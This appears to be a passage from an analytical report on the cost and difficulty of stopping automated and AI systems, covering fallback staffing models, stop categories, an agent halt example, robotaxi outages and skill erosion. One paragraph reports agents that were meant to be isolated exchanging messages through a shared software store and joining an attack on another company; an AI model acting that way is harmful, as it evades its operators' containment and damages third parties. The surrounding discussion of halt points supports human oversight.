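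If the office halts the process, it leaves 10,000 − 100*f* cases undone each month. At 200 euros per case, six months of undone cases cost 120,000 × (100 − *f*) euros. Halting avoids eight months of harm, valued at 8 million euros.

| Clerks still employed | Cost of halting (million euros) | Harm avoided (million euros) | Net gain from halting (million euros) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 8.0 | −4.0 |
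| 10 | 10.8 | 8.0 | −2.8 |
| 33 | 8.04 | 8.0 | −0.04 |
| 34 | 7.92 | 8.0 | 0.08 |
| 60 | 4.8 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Halting is therefore cheaper only if the office has 34 or more clerks. With 10 clerks, the backlog costs 1.8 million a month while the fault costs 1 million, and the savings from the last two months, when the office has its full staff and no faulty system, do not make up the difference. The fault is equally bad in every row, and the purchase price of the system does not affect the decision.

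These sums count everyone's losses together. Suppose instead that the public bears the harm from the fault and the office bears the cost of the backlog, perhaps because it has to pay for emergency loans. If the office halts the process, it gains nothing from ending the harm and pays 120,000 euros for every clerk it lacks, so at best it breaks even, and only if it has all 100 clerks.

Making the office pay for the harm would lead it to halt only if it still had enough staff. With 60 clerks, it would halt if it had to pay for more than 60% of the harm. With 10 clerks, it would carry on even if it had to pay for all of it, because the full harm, 8 million, is less than the 10.8 million that halting would cost. A penalty that arrives after the clerks have gone may compensate the victims, but it will not make the office halt. For a penalty to do that, the office must be able to predict it early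 enough to take it into account when deciding how many clerks to keep.

### The price of a fallback

Suppose the office needs 10 clerks anyway, for appeals and odd cases, and each additional clerk costs 48,000 euros a year. With only 10, it would keep the process running through a fault and lose 8 million euros. Keeping the other 90 costs 4.32 million euros a year and avoids that entire loss if a fault occurs. This pays if the chance of a fault in a given year is above 4.32/8, or 54%.

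Keeping 60 clerks instead of 10 costs an extra 2.4 million a year. When a fault occurs, the larger staff saves the office only 3.2 million, because there is still a backlog costing 4.8 million. The extra clerks therefore pay for themselves only if the annual chance of a fault is above 75%. In this model, a partial fallback is worse value than a full one. With fewer than 49 clerks, the extra staff would not pay for themselves even if a fault were certain every year.

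The first 23 additional clerks do not reduce the loss from a fault, because an office of 33 would still carry on through one. Each clerk beyond that saves about 120,000 euros per fault. Once departures bring the office down to 33 clerks, each further departure saves 48,000 euros and adds nothing to the loss from a fault, since the office would not have halted anyway. An office that has shrunk that far therefore has no financial reason to stop shrinking. This is a kind of increasing returns inside one organisation.

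The result about partial fallbacks depends heavily on assuming that every undone case costs the same. Suppose instead that 2,000 of the monthly cases are urgent and cost 600 euros each if undone, while the other 8,000 cost 100 euros each. The average is still 200 euros, but an office with 20 clerks can now decide all the urgent cases by hand, and its backlog over six months costs 4.8 million euros. The 10 extra clerks cost 480,000 euros a year and save 3.2 million per fault, so they are worth hiring if the annual chance of a fault is above 15%. Expanding from 20 clerks to 100 would be worthwhile only if that chance were above 80%. A small team that knows which cases to take first is then by far the best value. Since real claims differ in urgency, these assumptions are probably closer to the situation in most offices.

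The speed of rebuilding matters about as much. In the original example, all the recruits become useful at the end of the sixth month. If they became useful at a steady rate from the start, the backlog would cost half as much, and halting would be worthwhile even with no clerks. Keeping 100 clerks in reserve would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a fault were above 80%, because the office could recover fairly cheaply without them.

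A more severe fault lowers the break-even chance only so far, because an office with 10 clerks can always halt and take the 10.8 million loss. A full staff can't save it more than that, so in the original example the break-even chance never falls below 40%. If faults are much rarer than this, Liebowitz and Margolis would be right about the office: letting the clerks go was efficient, and so is carrying on after a moderate fault.

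The example also leaves out the recruits' wages, the clerks' own errors and the possibility of several faults in a year, and it assumes that a clerk who has not decided a case for years can still decide 100 a month. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) drops this assumption. It models a firm that chooses, over two periods, how much its workers engage with an improving AI system. Engagement slows the loss of the skill the firm needs if the AI fails. It can also attract workers who value a skill they could take to another employer. Easier recruitment may therefore offset some of what the firm spends on practice.

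### Keeping a choice open

The spare clerks produce nothing while the system works, so their only value is that they let the office change course if it learns something bad. Economists call this option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, set out the idea in 1974 for decisions such as building on wild land. If one choice is irreversible and better information will come later, a decision-maker who compares only the expected benefits will make the irreversible choice too often.

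Option value depends on getting the information. Suppose the benefits office has only an even chance of noticing a fault. The expected saving from 100 clerks then halves, and the break-even probability doubles from 54% to 108%. Because a probability can't exceed 100%, the clerks can never pay for themselves. The office needs both the clerks and someone to find faults, such as an appeals officer, because either is of little use without the other.

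Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back. They suggest that schools might be unable to get rid of language models even after it became clear that the models harm learning. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that none is coming. A sector should adopt once

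gain today > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

where μ is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the rate at which a disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The loss counts both the continuing damage and the output that the old technology would have produced.

In the paper's illustration, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, the expected wait for one is 20 years, and half of the adopting sectors cannot stop using the new technology. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The best path then takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. If the technology improves faster, the best path takes almost 60 years, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Private firms adopt sooner than they should because they bear only part of the damage. Bearing only part of the damage also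 kept the benefits office from halting.

The numbers are illustrative, and the one that matters most here, η = 0.5, is an assumption. If η were zero, the right-hand side would be zero and a sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive, so a sector with a reliable fallback has less reason to delay. The tax that Acemoglu and Lensman derive to correct firms' incentives is also higher for sectors that are more likely to get stuck. But their η stays the same however long a sector has used the technology, whereas the benefits office found it harder to go back each year. If η rises with use, an early trial is safer than the model implies, provided the office looks hard for faults while its caseworkers are still there.

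Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger only by waiting. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), society learns from use as well. Their regulator does not know what the firm knows and suspects that the firm cares too little about harm to others. They prove that the policy with the best worst-case outcome is a cap on how far the firm may expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The firm may expand more slowly than the cap allows, and if a firm that is too fond of risk still chooses to wait, society gains from the wait too. They write that restraint now gives "the option value of halting tomorrow", but in their model the scale of a technology can never go down, so halting only stops its growth. A speed limit would have helped the benefits office while it still had districts left to automate, but not in the fourth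 year.

### A model of delegation and lock-in

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, tries to explain why people keep delegating to AI as the results get worse. Hila treats the choice between checking an AI system's output and accepting it unchecked as a prisoner's dilemma. Each user does better by accepting, whatever the others do, but all of them would be better off if everyone checked. In the outcome Hila calls "delegation lock-in", careful users give up checking because they cannot keep pace with the majority.

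Hila then revises Arthur's payoff. The benefit of using AI when *n* people use it becomes P(*n*)/C + *rn*, where P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, and *r* is what each user gains from every other user. Quality falls as errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them. As long as *r* exceeds the loss of quality per unit of effort, each new user still makes the technology more attractive. The revision is useful because it shows how a technology could get worse through use and still keep its users.

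Hila's account of why an organisation cannot stop is incomplete. Hila defines the locked-in state by its high exit costs, but the equation includes neither these costs nor the payoff of the alternative. Hila also says quality may rise at first, but in the formula it falls from the start. The argument combines Arthur's model with a prisoner's dilemma, and the two imply different remedies. In Arthur's model, moving enough users at once would lead everyone else to follow. In a prisoner's dilemma, each user would go back to accepting unchecked results as soon as enforcement ended. The paper is theoretical and has no data to show which situation people are in.

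The model in Huang and Vishnoi's *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) is closer to the benefits office, although it too describes an individual. The learner gets better at a task with practice, loses skill by delegating, and delegates more when the AI appears to do better. If the amount of delegation is fixed, skill settles at a single level. If it responds to performance, two learners who start out almost alike can end up with very different levels of skill, and a more capable AI can widen the range of starting points that lead to low skill. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) goes further and concludes that people cannot regain a lost skill even after the AI is gone, because its equation makes learning proportional to the skill that remains. But under that equation skill grows back from any amount above zero, so the loss is permanent only if it is total. An organisation can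 also hire people who kept their skills by working elsewhere, though this gets harder as other offices automate too.

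## Processes with no safe point at which to stop

Even if the benefits office kept its caseworkers, stopping the system could still cause harm. If the director switches it off while it is sending the payment file, the bank may pay some tenants and miss others. Even with enough experienced caseworkers to take over the work, the office would first have to find out who had been paid.

### Tight coupling

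After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of why some systems cope so badly with disturbance. According to *Beyond Normal Accidents*, he thought two properties determine how prone a system is to accidents. One is interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators may not immediately see or understand. The other is tight coupling, where parts depend so closely on each other that trouble in one soon spreads to the rest.

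Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) describes tightly coupled systems as those in which processing cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal. These systems have little slack in supplies, equipment or staff, and they have buffers only where somebody designed them in. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay a step, change the order or improvise with whatever is at hand.

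*Normal Accidents*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives hospitals as an example because processes there must finish within a certain time once they have begun. A surgeon can easily refuse or postpone an operation before the first incision, but stopping after it is dangerous.

Coupling also depends on how long the interruption lasts. A university *Book Review* of Perrow measures speed against human thinking time, so a system is loosely coupled if its parts affect each other slowly compared with how fast people think. The benefits office can hold its payment file for six hours without much trouble, but not for a month.

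Perrow considered accidents inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. That conclusion is disputed, but his account of coupling is useful either way. A deliberate halt interrupts the neighbouring parts of such a system just as a breakdown does, although the person who orders it can choose the moment and warn people.

### Cutting the power and winding down

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways of stopping a machine, called stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains them for users of its robot arms. The standard does not cover office software, so the last column of the table is only an analogy.

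| Category | What happens to the machine | Rough equivalent for an AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The power goes off at once | The operator kills the program, whatever it is doing |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, and then the power goes off | The program finishes its current step, saves its records and exits |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, and the power stays on | The program pauses but keeps its memory and its access to accounts |

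A category 0 stop is quick, but it removes any control that depends on power. A heavy roller may coast until friction stops it, when its motor could have braked it sooner, and an electromagnet drops whatever it is holding. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, a short guide from a sensor maker, operators may use categories 0 and 1 in an emergency, but category 2 only to change the machine's operating mode. This is presumably because a machine that still has power can move again. A paused agent that still has access to a bank account poses a similar risk, though pausing it preserves the evidence of what it was doing.

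Some systems fail safe, while others must keep operating. Perez explains that in a common chemical plant design, losing power or a control signal drives the process towards its safe state. An aircraft in flight has no such state. When American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, their order took effect immediately but let planes already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing".

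Some stopped systems stay safe only while something else keeps running, so a second stop can undo the first even when each is reasonable on its own. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire, and the firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

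### Escalator, chemical plant and railway

Perez compares three older technologies to show how the requirements for a safe stop grow.

An escalator needs little more than a stop button within reach, because anyone can see the danger and stopping usually makes riders safer. But a sudden stop can throw people off balance, so for ordinary halts Washington's transit authority used a "glide stop" that brought the steps to rest within 60 inches, about a metre and a half. The authority also did not advertise its emergency buttons because it feared pranks. It put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

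A chemical plant has to be shut down in a set order. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check, and an abrupt halt can cause the runaway reaction or toxic release that the operators wanted to prevent. Engineers therefore work out the order in advance and back it with several layers of protection: trained operators who respond to alarms, automatic shutdown valves, relief valves and physical containment.

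The sequence helps only if somebody recognises when to begin it. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, operators attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar problem with condensation. The pressure actually came from liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

A railway also needs communication, because a train that stops safely may stand in the path of the next one. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, the guard of a stalled train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. A driver who set one off had to stop, then proceed cautiously and treat the absence of any further signal as danger. Crews later used radio, lineside telephones and a wire that they clipped across the rails to turn the signals behind the train to danger.

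On modern British trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who can carry on to a place where people can get out. This is sensible as long as passengers know somebody has heard them. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. It worked as designed, but they noticed little or no response, and about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

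An agent is difficult to stop for the same reasons as both the plant and the railway. It may be in the middle of a sequence, and other systems act on what it has already sent them.

### A purchasing agent, halted at six sites

Suppose a company that runs care homes uses an agent to order supplies and pay for them. At ten on a Tuesday morning, a manager notices that the agent has confused boxes with cartons of 24 boxes, and is ordering 24 times too much. At that moment the agent has four jobs in hand:

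- It has ordered the gloves and the supplier has the money.
- It has ordered the bed linen and instructed the bank to pay, but the bank will not release the payment until four in the afternoon.
- The model has decided on the food order, and the program is about to send it.
- The agent has not yet begun on the wound dressings, which the homes need by Thursday.

The agent consists of a model and a program. The model only produces text, such as an instruction to buy 40 cartons, and the program carries out the instruction using the company's accounts. Here the model runs on its provider's servers, and the program runs on a server the company rents from a cloud operator. Perez lists six places where somebody could halt such a system. In this example, they are as follows.

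| Site of the halt | Who controls it | What stops | What continues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model | The model's provider | New decisions, including the order for dressings | The program sends the food order it already has |
| The tool interfaces | The care company | Purchases through the account that the company closes | The program may retry, or e-mail the supplier if it still can |
| The program's server | The care company or the cloud operator | The program, perhaps halfway through sending the food order | The model goes on serving other users, and somebody or some automatic process may restart the program elsewhere |
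| The model's servers | The model's provider | Answers to every customer who relies on those servers | The program sends the food order |
| The processors | In principle, the chip maker or a regulator | Every model running on those chips | The program keeps running if its own server uses other chips |
| The power supply | The utility or the data centre | Every machine that loses power, including other customers' | Anything running in another building |

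None of the six halts cancels the linen payment, which the bank will release at four unless somebody contacts it first, and none returns the gloves or the money for them. The company's stock records stay wrong, and both suppliers have orders they believe are genuine. Perez calls such effects the "blind spot" of stopping because they lie outside the place where the agent runs.

Whoever halts the agent therefore has to separate pending actions from completed ones. The company may still be able to stop the linen payment, but it can only ask for a refund on the gloves. An opinion article in Gulf News makes the same point about payments, and warns that a "quiet dashboard" can make a problem seem over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. It also cites August 2026 guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which says that an emergency control may have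 to stop the agents' own processes and also cut their links to the infrastructure running their models.

If the company kills the program's server while the food order is going out, the supplier may have received the order even though the company's records do not show it. A program that restarts from those records could then order the food twice. A power cut is worse because it may also corrupt the logs needed to work out what happened.

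The tool interfaces are probably the best place for this company to start, because it controls them and can withdraw the agent's access to purchasing and e-mail without affecting anybody else. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* recommends this kind of narrow halt, because shutting down everything to stop one agent would also stop whatever shares its infrastructure. Its writer works for a data software company, but the reasoning is sound. After that, the manager should telephone the bank and the suppliers, copy the logs and shut down the program, and somebody will still have to order the dressings by hand before Thursday.

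The processors are the least practical place to stop an AI process today. Export controls govern who may acquire advanced chips, but they do not stop a chip that is already running. Researchers have proposed chips that would need a periodically renewed licence to keep working.

Perez notes that the list of six is also incomplete. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages through a shared store of software components, and 700 of them joined an attack on another company's systems. Closing that store would have been a seventh way to intervene.

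### Robotaxis that stopped in the road

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, had 829 cars in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m. It designs them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may cross, and waits for the answer.

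This arrangement worked for the first few hours. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that requests began to rise well above their usual volume at about 5 p.m. Answers slowed, and some cars waited at the dark junctions. The company suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Over the eleven hours, Waymo recorded 1,593 stops in which a car stood for two minutes or more and could not proceed without help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or others retrieved the remaining cars by hand. The total includes waits caused by congestion and other drivers, so it overstates the cars' effect on traffic. Waymo also counted more than 7,000 dark signals that its cars crossed successfully (Bloomberg, *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025).

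Still, a small share of bad stops did harm. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports at least 63 manual retrievals. It says at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. SFCTA also says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

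City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one caller waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. At a hearing in March, Waymo apologised but would not tell the city's supervisors how many remote workers it has for each car, or how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how large a surge Waymo could handle.

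A single car that stops and asks for help is usually behaving sensibly. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that such cars generally stop when they are unsure, and that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure", not a software fault in the cars. Waymo's safe state for one car depended on a remote worker being free to answer, but the blackout left hundreds of cars needing one at once. Some stopped cars also blocked others, as a commentary at Stanford CIS points out, so crews might have had to clear them in a particular order. Railways faced the same problem in the nineteenth century.

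Waymo's suspension of the whole service was closer to a category 1 stop. The company instructed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It has since reduced the harm from stopping partly by making its cars stop less often. Waymo can now alert the whole fleet to a regional power cut, so cars don't have to request help at each dark traffic light, its director of product management said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

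Baidu had a similar failure in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of its robotaxis reportedly stopped, some of them in live traffic. According to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), a suspected system failure triggered the cars' safety stops. Police reported no injuries, but other vehicles rear-ended some of the cars, and one passenger spent nearly two hours on a 20-minute trip.

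Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, suspected a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system. Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). To do that, a car has to keep driving briefly without outside help, so it needs some of the capacity to keep operating that an aircraft needs.

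China later suspended new permits for autonomous vehicles, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). The suspension kept companies from adding cars, starting new tests or entering new cities. Like the speed limits in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, it restricted growth without stopping the cars already in service.

Neither company was in compulsory continuation. Waymo suspended its service within an hour of the surge and reopened most of it the next day, and its customers had other ways to travel. Both cases show that a halt can do harm even when the organisation is able and willing to order one.

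### Does good engineering always supply a safe state?

An engineer might object that all these failures are design faults, because a competent designer gives every process a state in which it can stop without harm. This is right for much office software, and designers have three well-known ways to provide such a state.

Engineers can make each step reversible, for example by moving a deleted file to a folder from which staff can restore it. They can group changes into a transaction, which the database either completes in full or undoes entirely. Or they can let the process drain its queue, so that it accepts no new cases and finishes the ones it has begun. If the care company's agent had only been updating a stock list, a transaction would have made it safe to stop at any moment.

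Draining is less safe when the process itself is doing the harm, because the harm continues until the queue is empty. Suppose an agent has 300 orders half processed. If the company kills the agent, a clerk must check each order at a cost of 10 euros, or 3,000 euros in all. Draining the queue takes six hours and requires no checking, so it is cheaper only if the fault costs less than 500 euros an hour. At the benefits office, finishing the queue would wrongly cut more people's benefits, so draining might do more damage than stopping abruptly.

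Rollback works only on records that the organisation controls. The care company can correct its own stock list, but a refund from the glove supplier is a new payment that the supplier has to agree to. If a wrongful cut makes a tenant lose their flat, correcting the database will not get the flat back.

Designers can put off this point by delaying the irreversible step. The linen payment in the example could be recovered only because the bank held it until four. Perez proposes such delays for some transfers, deletions and messages, with exceptions where waiting would be dangerous. A hospital could hold a large payment to a supplier overnight, but not an urgent order for blood.

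Drawing on a June 2025 survey by Su and colleagues, Perez reports that many deployed agents lack even the ordinary protections of rollback, transactional safeguards and a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach). Agents have changed a great deal since then, so the survey may overstate the problem today. But it supports the objection in one respect, since a company could add any of these protections to an agent that lacks them.

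The objection is weakest for processes that serve a continuous need. An aircraft can stop safely only on the ground, and the crew has to keep flying to get there. A ventilator cannot stop while a patient depends on it, however its software is redesigned, although a nurse could take over with a hand-operated pump. The benefits office is in a similar position, because tenants would still need their rent paid even if its model could stop cleanly between any two claims.

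## Losing the ability to do the work without the system

Two former caseworkers were still in the benefits office when the fault was found, but nobody could be sure they still knew how to decide a claim. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such doubts are reasonable in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the operators of industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so someone who was an expert before the work was automated may be a beginner again by the time the machine fails. Knowledge fades too, because people easily recall only what they use often, and they test what they know by acting on it.

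Taking over also requires more skill than routine operation, because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant had learned the work by hand, and that the plant relied on skills their successors would never acquire. She concluded that the most reliable systems, where people rarely have to step in, may need the most spending on training. That spending is hard to justify to a finance department, because each year without a failure makes the training look less necessary.

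### A Finnish accounting firm

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied a firm where this had happened, and described it in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and at greater length in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). The firm, which they call AccComp, has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps accounts for other companies, including their fixed-asset accounts. When a client buys a building or a van, the accountant spreads the cost over several years as depreciation. Finnish rules let a company record one amount of depreciation in its accounts and another in its tax return. Someone has to track the difference, or it grows each year and becomes hard to trace.

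From 2008 AccComp used a specialist program for this, which followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. An accountant entered the price of the asset and the method of depreciation, and the program did the calculations and filled in a form identical to the tax office's own. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask, which one accountant copied and pasted into her replies.

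The program was very reliable, but AccComp withdrew it in 2015 because its managers wanted one accounting system in place of several. The new system had no function for fixed assets, so the accountants had to return to spreadsheets. The managers had not realised how much the old program did. The accountants had asked for features to be carried over, but they could not list everything they needed because they did not know about some of it. The managers left out one function as a luxury, but it turned out to allocate the depreciation differences. The accountant whose job was to keep up with the rules disliked the change and soon left the firm.

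Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets did not match. Nobody had allocated the differences. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. AccComp had to hire consultants from the maker of the program it had dropped, and they reconstructed the missing amounts.

The accountants then taught themselves the work again. They opened old client files in an offline copy of the program and worked backwards from its results to its method. They studied its manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments for help. The firm held workshops on example cases and made outside courses compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the withdrawal, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

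Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a loop. An accountant can make tedious work easier by getting good at it, which takes years, or by leaving it to software, which helps at once. Because the program kept being right, the accountants stopped checking its reports and paid little attention when the rules changed. Their skill declined, which made working by hand harder and the program more attractive. Managers were in a similar loop. Because results were good, they saw no reason to insist on training or to test what anyone knew. Neither loop produced a warning while the program was running. The accountants could look up an explanation of each calculation in the program but seldom did, and knowing that an explanation was available may have made them more comfortable about not understanding.

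The evidence is weak in places. The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people, only three of whom had used both systems for this work. The researchers arrived after the withdrawal and never tested anyone's skill, so their account of the decline relies on what people remembered. The 2018 paper says the firm had used the program for over a decade, but the 2023 paper says seven years. One of the three accountants had not done this work by hand before the program arrived, so she had never acquired the skill, which makes her an example of Bainbridge's second generation.

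AccComp's managers believed they could safely stop using the program, but nobody had checked. Their mistake was the opposite of the one Staab accused Moltke of making. An organisation that found a fault in such a program and wanted to switch it off would be in the same position, except that it might have days to prepare.

### Measuring the loss

The best-known measurement of skill loss among clinicians comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to AI in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish clinics had begun using AI that marks possible growths on the screen during an examination of the bowel. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 examinations, used it for only some patients. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its arrival with those done without AI in the three months after. The share of patients in whom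 doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

A fall of that size in three months is surprising, and lost skill may not be the only explanation. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI or not, so a change in the patients or the workload could account for some of it. The doctors may also have been looking less carefully while keeping their skill, in which case they might recover quickly. The study did not follow them for long enough to tell.

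*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers, mostly junior, completed tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half of them had an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need to supervise AI-written code. The assisted group did not complete the tasks significantly faster. Those who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so they may have been keener to learn.

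This experiment has a stronger design than the Polish study, but it lasted only one session and concerns a different problem. It shows that people learn less of a new skill when AI does the work, not that experienced programmers forget an old one. *The enrichment paradox* reports a similar result from a trial with school students. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower on exams without it, but the deficit disappeared in a group whose AI gave hints instead of answers.

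Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that software firms may not notice such losses, because AI produces plausible code whether or not anyone on the staff could have written it. Firms then hire fewer beginners, and so have fewer experts later. The argument is reasonable and close to what happened at AccComp, but Rohde offers no measurement of skill. Rohde cites a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR, which found that experienced programmers were 19% slower when they used AI on their own projects. The trial did not measure their ability to work without AI, and the tools have improved greatly since.

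### The enrichment paradox model

If skill does fade, the cost of stopping depends on how fast it comes back. *The enrichment paradox*, whose claim that lost skill is irrecoverable came up earlier, gives the most pessimistic answer. The model follows a population's skill *H* and the share *D* of tasks that people delegate to AI, both between 0 and 1. Skill changes according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

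The first term, learning, grows with the share of tasks people still do themselves and with the skill they already have. The constant ε, set at 0.01, stands for what a complete beginner can learn from. The second term, forgetting, grows with delegation. In a second equation, people delegate more whenever the AI's capability *K* exceeds their own skill, and also when others around them delegate. Losing skill therefore leads people to delegate more, which causes them to lose more skill.

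In simulations of 100 people, average skill falls most steeply when *K* reaches about 0.85, where 1 is the level of a human expert. Skill settles at 0.59 at that point and at 0.16 when *K* is 0.90. Requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raises the 0.16 to 0.31, which is still low.

The threshold depends on random variation in the simulation. Without that variation, the equations allow a fully skilled population that does not delegate to stay that way for any *K* below 1. Random setbacks push some people below the AI's level, and they then delegate more and their skill declines. The paper calls the threshold a hypothesis. It fits the learning equation to 15 countries' school mathematics results, with internet use as a proxy for delegation, but those results change only gradually, so they cannot show whether a threshold exists.

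The forgetting rates are also weakly supported. The paper takes one result from each of four fields and chooses a rate that reproduces it, so the match does not test the model. For airline pilots, it treats a 38% failure rate on a simulator task as a 38% loss of skill, but the share of pilots who fail a task does not measure how much skill they have lost on average.

Recovery is so slow because learning is assumed to be proportional to remaining skill. The table shows how long a population would take to get back to half of full skill once the AI is gone, using the paper's learning rate of α = 0.05. The last column shows the time without that assumption, when people learn at a rate that depends only on how much they still have to learn.

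| Skill left when the AI is removed | Time to reach 0.5 in the model | Time if learning does not depend on existing skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 92 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 42 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 17 | 7 |

The paper gives a recovery time of about 2,000 units in one place and 77.8 in another. The larger figure seems to come from assuming that learning stays as slow as it is at the very slow start, whereas in the equation it speeds up as skill returns. Solving the equation gives 92. So even if one accepts the model, the prediction that a society would need centuries to recover from a decade of delegation is much weaker than it looks.

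The Finnish recovery is in the direction the equation predicts, since skill rose once the program was gone and people had to practise. It does not fit the claim that recovery is impractical, but it is a weak test of that claim. Nobody measured the accountants' skill before or after, and the paper does not give the length of its time units in months of office work, so two years could count as fast or slow. The accountants also started well above zero, because they were trained professionals who had forgotten one part of their work, and at least one had done it by hand for years.

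More importantly, they could learn from the software company's consultants and the Chamber of Commerce's teachers, who still knew how to do the calculations. The model accounts for teaching only through the small constant ε, so its pessimistic conclusion deserves more weight in a profession where every firm has automated the same task for a generation.

### Denmark switches off its debt collector

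Denmark halted a much larger system. In 2005 it decided to have one body, the tax authority SKAT, collect 490 kinds of debt owed to the public sector, including unpaid taxes and fines. In September 2013 SKAT launched EFI (*Et Fælles Inddrivelsessystem*, "a shared collection system"), which was meant to collect these debts with very little human work. EFI determined how to pursue each debtor, and a companion program, DMI, managed the debts.

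*Report on SKAT's management of arrears* (2014), by the state auditor Rigsrevisionen, found that SKAT knew about serious faults before the system's launch. SKAT expected wrong expiry dates to carry over from the old records. It also knew that some functions would be missing at first, but had not planned how many people it would need to do that work by hand. A year after the launch, SKAT moved 80% of its collection resources to fixing the problems, leaving 20% for collecting debts. The repairs thus took up staff who might have served as a fallback.

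The tax ministry hired the consultancy Accenture to examine both programs. Accenture's *Overlay Report* (2015) counted about 1,000 errors after the launch and found that two years of repairs had not reduced the number much. The programs could handle only very simple cases. The last trial transfer of data before the launch had covered only 49% of the records, and major functions had not worked, but the project went ahead. Accenture advised Denmark to phase out both programs in a gradual, controlled way, keeping any usable parts until a replacement was ready.

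SKAT stopped more abruptly, suspending all automatic collection on 8 September 2015, 16 days before the date on Accenture's report. It had been collecting some debts without legal authority, and a slow phase-out could have prolonged this. SKAT then had to write instructions and train caseworkers to collect by hand. Lost skill was probably a smaller problem here than the number of claims, since EFI had run for only two years but, together with DMI, held more than 30 million.

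According to CPH Post's *Danes owe the state over 90 billion kroner on unpaid tax*, debts to the state rose by 19.3 billion kroner between June 2015 and June 2016, or roughly 1.5 billion kroner (200 million euros) a month. Before that, they had risen by 3 to 4 billion kroner a year. The newspaper blamed the increase on EFI's collapse, but the figure greatly overstates what the halt cost.

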